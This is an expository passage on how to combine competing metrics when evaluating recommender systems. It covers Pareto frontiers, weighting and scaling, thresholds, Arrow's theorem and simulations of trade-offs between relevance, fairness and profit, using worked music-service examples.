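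A fairer comparison would set the participants' system against one that used the same factors but only the staff's views. Lee and colleagues already had the three staff members' models, so they could have run the same 1,760 donations through those alone and seen what the other 20 participants changed. Someone would still have to decide which differences counted as improvements, and people who disagreed about the weights might disagree about that too.

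Participants said the process made the system fairer and increased their trust in it. They included staff who learned that volunteers minded long drives less than the staff had assumed. These reports are evidence of how participation feels, and an organisation could produce the same feeling with a friendly consultation that changed nothing.

The case for participation rests on legitimacy as well as outcomes. Lee and colleagues call a policy legitimate when the people it governs have good reason to support it, and having had a real say is such a reason even if an expert would have chosen the same weights. The drivers and food pantry managers who built the models have that reason, but the families who eat the food would need a different one.

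## Combining metrics when interests conflict

Suppose a music service is choosing between two systems from an earlier example. System A serves eight pop listeners very well and two folk listeners badly, with an average accuracy of 0.76. System B serves everyone fairly well and averages 0.74. After talking to musicians, the service also measures the share of plays that goes to small artists, which is 5% under A and 15% under B. System A is therefore slightly better for listeners on average but much worse for small artists.

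### The Pareto frontier

Burke and colleagues write a system's results as a *score vector*, a list with one number for each metric. A's vector is (0.76, 0.05) and B's is (0.74, 0.15). One system *dominates* another if it scores at least as well on every metric and better on at least one. Suppose a third system, C, scores (0.50, 0.10). B dominates C, so someone who cares only about these two metrics has no reason to choose C. Neither A nor B dominates the other. The systems that no other system dominates form the *Pareto frontier*, which here consists of A and B.

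Discarding dominated systems requires no view about how much listeners matter compared with artists, and it can shorten a list considerably. In *Robustness Analysis of Pareto-based Joint Evaluation of Fairness and Relevance*, Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues (2026) tested 16 systems on data from the music site Last.fm. The systems were four algorithms, each used alone and with each of three methods of spreading exposure more evenly. Nine of the 16 were worse than some other system on both nDCG and the Gini index of exposure. A team could discard those nine, which include every version of two of the algorithms.

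Seven systems would remain. The most accurate had an nDCG of 0.26 and a Gini index of 0.87, and the most equal had 0.10 and 0.70. Being on the frontier is no reason to prefer any of the seven over the others. A system that was slightly better for listeners than every other would be on the frontier even if it gave small artists nothing. More metrics make the problem worse. Chia, Attanasio and colleagues (2023) point out in *E Pluribus Unum*, a review of the EvalRS competition they organised, that the number of undominated systems grows exponentially with the number of metrics.

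The frontier also depends on which metrics the team includes. If C earned the service the most money, adding revenue as a metric would put C on the frontier. Leaving out a stakeholder's metric can therefore eliminate the system that stakeholder would have chosen, before anyone discusses weights.

### Weights and scales

One way to choose between A and B is to multiply each score by a weight and add the results. If accuracy has a weight of *w* and the artists' share has a weight of 1 − *w*, the totals are:

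A = 0.76*w* + 0.05(1 − *w*)

B = 0.74*w* + 0.15(1 − *w*)

A is ahead by 0.02*w* on accuracy and behind by 0.10(1 − *w*) on the artists' share, so it scores higher overall only if *w*, the weight on accuracy, is more than 0.83. Someone who chooses A by this method must think that a point of accuracy is worth more than five points of the artists' share.

The value judgement seems to depend on the scale the team chooses as well as the weight, because the weight means little without a scale. The team might divide the artists' share by a target of 50%, to show how close each system comes to it. Or it might rescale both metrics so that the worst candidate scores 0 and the best scores 1.

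| How the team expresses the scores | System A | System B | Accuracy weight A needs to win |
|---|---|---|---|
| As measured | 0.76, 0.05 | 0.74, 0.15 | More than 0.83 |
| Artists' share divided by the 50% target | 0.76, 0.10 | 0.74, 0.30 | More than 0.91 |
| Both metrics rescaled from 0 to 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | More than 0.50 |

A manager who gives accuracy a weight of 0.6 will choose B on the first two scales and A on the third, so her statement that listeners count for 60% doesn't specify what she is willing to give up for them.

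Rescaling from 0 to 1 treats 0.02 of accuracy as equal to a tenth of all plays only because those are the gaps between the two candidates, so it is less neutral than it looks. If the team also compares C, a system nobody would choose, accuracy runs from 0.50 to 0.76, and B's rescaled accuracy rises from 0 to 0.92. A then wins only if accuracy has a weight above 0.93, so the manager would switch from A to B.

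The conflict depends on how the team averaged over listeners. If it had weighted the pop and folk groups equally, B would have beaten A on accuracy too, and would therefore have dominated A.

### A weight nobody intended

In the 2022 EvalRS challenge, 50 teams competed to build systems that recommend songs. The organisers judged entries on accuracy, on fairness between groups, and on tests such as whether a wrong recommendation resembled the right song. They rescaled each metric so that a simple baseline scored 0 and the best early entry scored 1, then gave fairness and the other tests slightly more weight than accuracy.

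Chia and colleagues later compared these scores with the trade-offs the entries had made. A metric for fairness between heavy and light listeners had effectively counted 14 times as much as hit rate, the main accuracy metric, far more than the organisers had intended.

Their guidelines recommend first putting the two metrics on a common scale. The organisers should run an early round, find the entries that no other entry dominates, and fit a line to them. The line shows how much accuracy these entries lost for each point of fairness gained, which was about 7.9 points of hit rate in the 2022 data. If the organisers think the two matter equally, they count one point of fairness as 7.9 points of hit rate. If not, they adjust this with an explicit weight, which the guidelines leave to human judgement.

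This is a clear improvement, because people can now see the weight and argue about it. But the line shows what existing systems can do, not what anyone should accept. If a better algorithm lost only two points of hit rate for each point of fairness gained, the method would give fairness much less weight, even though unfair treatment would matter just as much to the people who suffered it.

### Minimum thresholds

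A team can instead turn one metric into a requirement. If it requires that small artists get at least 10% of plays and then picks the most accurate system that qualifies, it will choose B. With a 5% minimum it will choose A, and with a 20% minimum neither system qualifies. The team makes a value judgement when it sets the minimum and when it decides which metric to make a requirement and which to maximise.

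A threshold suits cases where some claims should not be traded off against other people's gains. For example, a job site shouldn't be able to make up for illegal discrimination by pleasing more employers. But results above the minimum don't improve the score, so if two music systems both meet it, one that gives small artists 10% of plays scores the same as one that gives them 30%.

People may also aim only to meet a minimum threshold. The EvalRS competition gave a score of zero to any entry whose hit rate fell below a threshold, because a system can easily look fair by serving everyone badly. Many teams then submitted entries with hit rates only slightly above it. Chia and colleagues think the rule encouraged teams to game the competition, although it kept out the least accurate systems.

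### Distance from the frontier

Another method is to choose a point on the frontier as an ideal and pick the system that comes closest to it. Rampisela and colleagues calculate their frontier from the test data instead of from the systems they are comparing. Their program starts with the most relevant recommendations possible, using the hidden items each person chose. It then repeatedly replaces the most frequently recommended item with a rarer one and records how relevance falls as exposure becomes more equal.

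A setting called alpha determines where the ideal point lies on the frontier. At 0 it is at the end where relevance is highest, at 1 it is at the fairest end, and at 0.5 it is halfway between them. The value judgement lies mainly in choosing alpha. Suppose the music service's ideal point could be either (0.90, 0.05) or (0.80, 0.30), depending on alpha. A is closer to the first point (0.14 away, compared with 0.19 for B), while B is closer to the second (0.16 away, compared with 0.25 for A).

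The distance measure also matters. Rampisela and colleagues use straight-line distance, which penalizes one large shortfall more than two smaller ones with the same total. A system that falls short of the ideal by 0.4 on one metric and matches it on the other is 0.4 away, while one that falls short by 0.2 on both is only about 0.28 away. Adding the shortfalls would make the two systems tie. The researchers show that adding shortfalls ranks systems in the same order as the plain average, provided no system beats the ideal point on either metric. Choosing straight-line distance over the sum therefore expresses a preference for balance between the metrics.

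### Learning from expert judgements

Burke and colleagues also suggest showing experts pairs of score vectors and asking which is better overall, so that software can infer how the experts weigh the metrics. The food charity in Pittsburgh did something similar when it asked people to compare pairs of organisations.

If an expert prefers B to A and is weighing the scores as measured, her accuracy weight must be below 0.83. If she also prefers A to a system that scores (0.72, 0.10), her weight must be above 0.56. A few more comparisons would narrow the range further.

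This spares her from inventing a number, and it avoids the problem of scale because she sees what each system would do. The value judgement is now the choice of expert. A musician would probably give different answers from an engineer, and averaging their answers would require deciding how much each counts. The software must also assume a form for her reasoning, and a weighted sum will misrepresent it if she has a minimum in mind for small artists.

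### Treating metrics as votes

A team might hope to avoid weights and scales by using only the order in which each metric ranks the systems. Suppose the listeners' metric, the artists' metric and the platform's revenue rank three new systems as follows:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listeners | X | Y | Z |
| Artists | Y | Z | X |
| Platform | Z | X | Y |

Listeners and the platform do better with X than with Y, so X beats Y by two votes to one. Listeners and artists do better with Y than with Z, so Y beats Z by two to one. But the platform and artists do better with Z than with X, so Z beats X by two to one. Whichever system the team chooses, two of the three stakeholders would do better with another.

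Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, found cycles like this in real test results for language models, though not for recommender systems. On formal logic questions scored for accuracy, speed and brevity, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on two of the three metrics, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on two. When the researchers searched combinations of three metrics, they found a cycle in 51 of 57 subjects.

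Averaging each system's ranks avoids cycles, but adding another system can reverse the order of two already ranked. On history questions, Claude 3 Opus had a better average rank than GPT-3.5 until the researchers added Llama 2. Llama 2 was less accurate than all the other models, but its speed was between those of Claude 3 Opus and GPT-3.5. Adding it therefore lowered Claude 3 Opus's speed rank but not GPT-3.5's, and GPT-3.5 moved ahead overall. The researchers found such reversals in 44 of the 57 subjects.

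### Arrow's theorem

In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no clever voting rule can avoid all such problems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) presents the theorem as an answer to a basic question, which is how to turn individual preferences into a collective ordering from better to worse. With at least two voters and at least three options, no rule based only on rankings can meet all of these conditions:

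- The rule gives a complete and consistent overall ranking, whatever rankings the voters submit.
- If every voter prefers X to Y, the overall ranking puts X above Y.
- Whether X or Y comes higher overall depends only on how the voters rank those two.
- No single voter's preferences always decide the result.

Majority voting fails the first condition because it can produce cycles. Averaging ranks fails the third, as Llama 2 showed.

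One option is to stop requiring the rule to work for every possible set of rankings. Gordienko and colleagues note that metrics tend to be related in regular ways, so some combinations of rankings may never occur. Majority voting works, for example, if the team can arrange the systems in a line so that each metric ranks one system highest and the others lower the further they are from it. With three systems, no metric then ranks the middle one last. In the example above, each system comes last in at least one ranking. If the platform had ranked them Z, Y, X, Y would have beaten both of the others. The researchers tested 3,486 combinations of models and metrics and found that this pattern held in all 57 subjects for 1,426 of them, or 41%.

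When the pattern holds, a team can get a consistent result without choosing any weights, but giving each metric one vote, however much is at stake, is itself a judgement. If a team used two accuracy metrics and one fairness metric, the accuracy metrics would outvote the fairness metric whenever they agreed.

### Comparing gains across people

The other solution is to use the size of each gain as well as the order. *Joint aggregation of cardinal and ordinal evaluations* (2021) cites a proof by Keeney that averaging numerical ratings meets all of Arrow's conditions. The ratings must be on a fixed scale, however. Rescaling them to fit the current candidates could again let a system nobody wanted change the order of the other two, as C did.

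Suppose each stakeholder rates the three systems out of 10:

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listeners | 10 | 8 | 1 |
| Artists | 4 | 10 | 7 |
| Platform | 4 | 2 | 10 |
| Total | 18 | 20 | 18 |
| Total if the platform's points count double | 22 | 22 | 28 |

Y wins if everyone's points count equally, and Z wins if the platform's points count double. Adding up the points removes the cycle only because someone has decided how many points of a listener's enjoyment are worth one point of the platform's revenue.

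Facts can inform this decision. Researchers could find out what an extra point represents, such as a pleasant evening for a listener or enough income for a musician to pay the rent. But they couldn't measure how many pleasant evenings would justify a musician missing the rent. Treating every point as equal also implies an answer to that question, so escaping Arrow's theorem in this way requires an ethical judgement.

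### Relevance against profit

Researchers have used simulations to study how far the interests of consumers and companies conflict. Burke and colleagues describe one in which a shop recommends the most profitable item among those whose predicted customer rating is above a threshold. With a threshold of 4.9 out of 5, the shop has few profitable items to choose from. At 3.0, it can find very profitable items, but customers reject many of them. Profit was highest with a threshold of 4.5.

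Ghanem, Leitner and Jannach (2022), in *Balancing Consumer and Business Value of Recommender Systems*, added the effect of time. They simulated a film service with 610 customers, whose tastes came from real ratings. The service ranked each film by a weighted sum of the customer's predicted rating and the film's profit, both scored out of 5. Customers who enjoyed a film trusted the service more and were more likely to buy again, while disappointed customers trusted it less. Customers could also share their experiences on social media.

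The researchers compared several weights. With ratings and profit each weighted 0.5, a film rated 4.0 with a profit of 4 scores 4.0 and ranks above a film rated 4.5 with a profit of 1, which scores 2.75. With ratings weighted 0.9 and profit 0.1, the higher-rated film ranks first, with 4.15 to the other's 4.0.

Putting most of the weight on profit earned far more at first, but customers lost trust. Over the whole simulation, the 0.9 weight earned the most, about 20% more than ranking by ratings alone or by profit alone. The advantage grew when customers relied heavily on social media.

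This suggests that a company has less reason to exploit its customers when it considers long-term profit than when it looks only at the current quarter. But the researchers invented the profit figures and assumed that disappointed customers buy less. The conflict could be much sharper on a platform that people find hard to leave.

Both simulations also define the best compromise as the most profitable one, so consumers' satisfaction counts only because dissatisfied people reject recommendations or stop buying. With the 0.9 weight, the system still sometimes recommends a film the customer would like less because it earns more. The simulation can't show whether that is acceptable, and it leaves out the people who make the films.

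### Relevance against fairness

Rampisela and colleagues tested their 16 systems on six datasets, covering music, films, short videos, beauty products and jokes. On every dataset, the system with the most relevant recommendations was not the one that shared exposure most equally among items.

Two ways of combining the scores, the plain average and the distance from the midpoint of the frontier, produced different winners in 29% of comparisons. The winners differed in 58% of comparisons on the Last.fm data and in none on the beauty products data, where every system's recommendations were about equally poor. A researcher's choice of method can therefore decide which system wins, although both methods are meant to give the two metrics equal importance.

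The researchers advise against averaging for a good reason, which is that the metric whose scores vary more tends to dominate the result. But they also say that the average leads to a false conclusion when it picks a different system from their own method. That claim assumes that the midpoint is the right ideal. On their data, selecting by the midpoint never picked the most relevant system and picked the most equal one about half the time. Someone who cares mainly about relevance could reasonably find this unbalanced.

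Fairness and relevance hardly conflicted on two datasets, one of short videos and one of jokes. On both, the frontier included recommendations that came close to the best possible score for fairness and relevance together. The systems scored well below this, so their trade-offs came partly from their own limitations rather than from a clash of interests between consumers and providers. However, the ideal recommendations were based on which items each person would later choose, information that no real system has.

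### Who gains when people can switch

Interests can also conflict within a group. Buhayh, Canel and colleagues (2026), in *Multistakeholder Impacts of Profile Portability in a Recommender Ecosystem*, simulated what happens when people who are unhappy with a general recommender can switch to one that specialises in a niche. They compared four rules for what happens to a person's data when she switches:

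- Under *algorithm-specific* profiles, each recommender keeps its own data and shares nothing.
- Under *cold start*, the old recommender deletes the data and the new one starts from nothing.
- Under *user ownership*, she takes her data with her and the old recommender loses it.
- Under a *universal profile*, both recommenders can use the data.

The table shows one set of results, for video games, with platform games as the niche and ItemKNN as the algorithm. Each figure is the change from having only the general recommender. For consumers, it measures how well recommendations matched their tastes, and for providers, how often people clicked on their games.

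| Rule | Niche consumers | Other consumers | Niche providers | Other providers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm-specific | +192% | −3% | +144% | −9% |
| Cold start | +192% | −18% | +167% | −5% |
| User ownership | +28% | −26% | +148% | −20% |
| Universal profile | +22% | −13% | +19% | −19% |

For all four groups, cold start is better than user ownership, and algorithm-specific profiles are better than a universal profile. That leaves those two rules and the option of having no niche recommender on the frontier. Buhayh and colleagues suggest that shared data harms the niche recommender by filling it with the histories of people who have other tastes.

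This doesn't mean people should have no right to move their data, because the table has no column for control over personal information. If it had one, user ownership would return to the frontier. Buhayh and colleagues similarly say there are reasons other than accuracy to let people transfer and delete their data.

The simulation also shows that whether the niche recommender counts as an improvement depends on how consumers are weighted. With algorithm-specific profiles, recommendations for niche consumers became nearly three times as good. But niche consumers were only 2% of all consumers, so a slight loss for everyone else lowered the overall average by about 1%. An average that gave the two groups equal weight would have shown a large improvement.

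These results are only one case. Across the 36 combinations of three datasets, three algorithms and four rules, niche consumers gained in 35 and other consumers in seven. Results for niche providers ranged from a loss of 63% to a gain of 357%, and no rule was consistently best for providers.

### Whether to merge metrics at all

Since every method of combining metrics involves a contestable judgement, some researchers prefer not to combine them. *Partial Rankings of Optimizers* (2024), which compares programs that search for the best solution to a mathematical problem, criticises the usual practice of forcing several criteria into one complete ranking. A partial ranking can place B above C without ranking A against B. Burke and colleagues also accept that separate scores are sometimes enough.

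That suits a research paper, but people usually object that a company has to release one system, as Spotify had to choose one podcast shelf. If the music service releases A, it has treated 0.02 of accuracy as more important than a tenth of all plays going to small artists, whether or not anyone wrote down a weight.

The reply is correct about that decision, but it doesn't show that the service needs a formula. One choice shows only that the team preferred A's results to B's. The team might have reached that preference by discussing the two systems, and it might weigh accuracy differently next time for good reasons. A formula would make its decisions more consistent and easier to check, but people could learn to game it.

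A team may also be able to avoid the choice by finding a better system. If the service used A for pop listeners and B for folk listeners, average accuracy would rise to 0.86, higher than either system alone. This combination would dominate A as long as small artists kept at least 5% of plays. The service might still have to choose between the combination and B, but listeners would gain much more in exchange for the plays artists lost than they would under A.

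The service can publish the trade-off it accepted, whichever system it releases. "We gave up a tenth of all plays for small artists to gain 0.02 in accuracy" is more informative than a weight of 0.85, because its meaning doesn't depend on how the team scaled the metrics. Musicians who don't know what nDCG is could also use the statement to ask what listeners gained in return for the lost plays.
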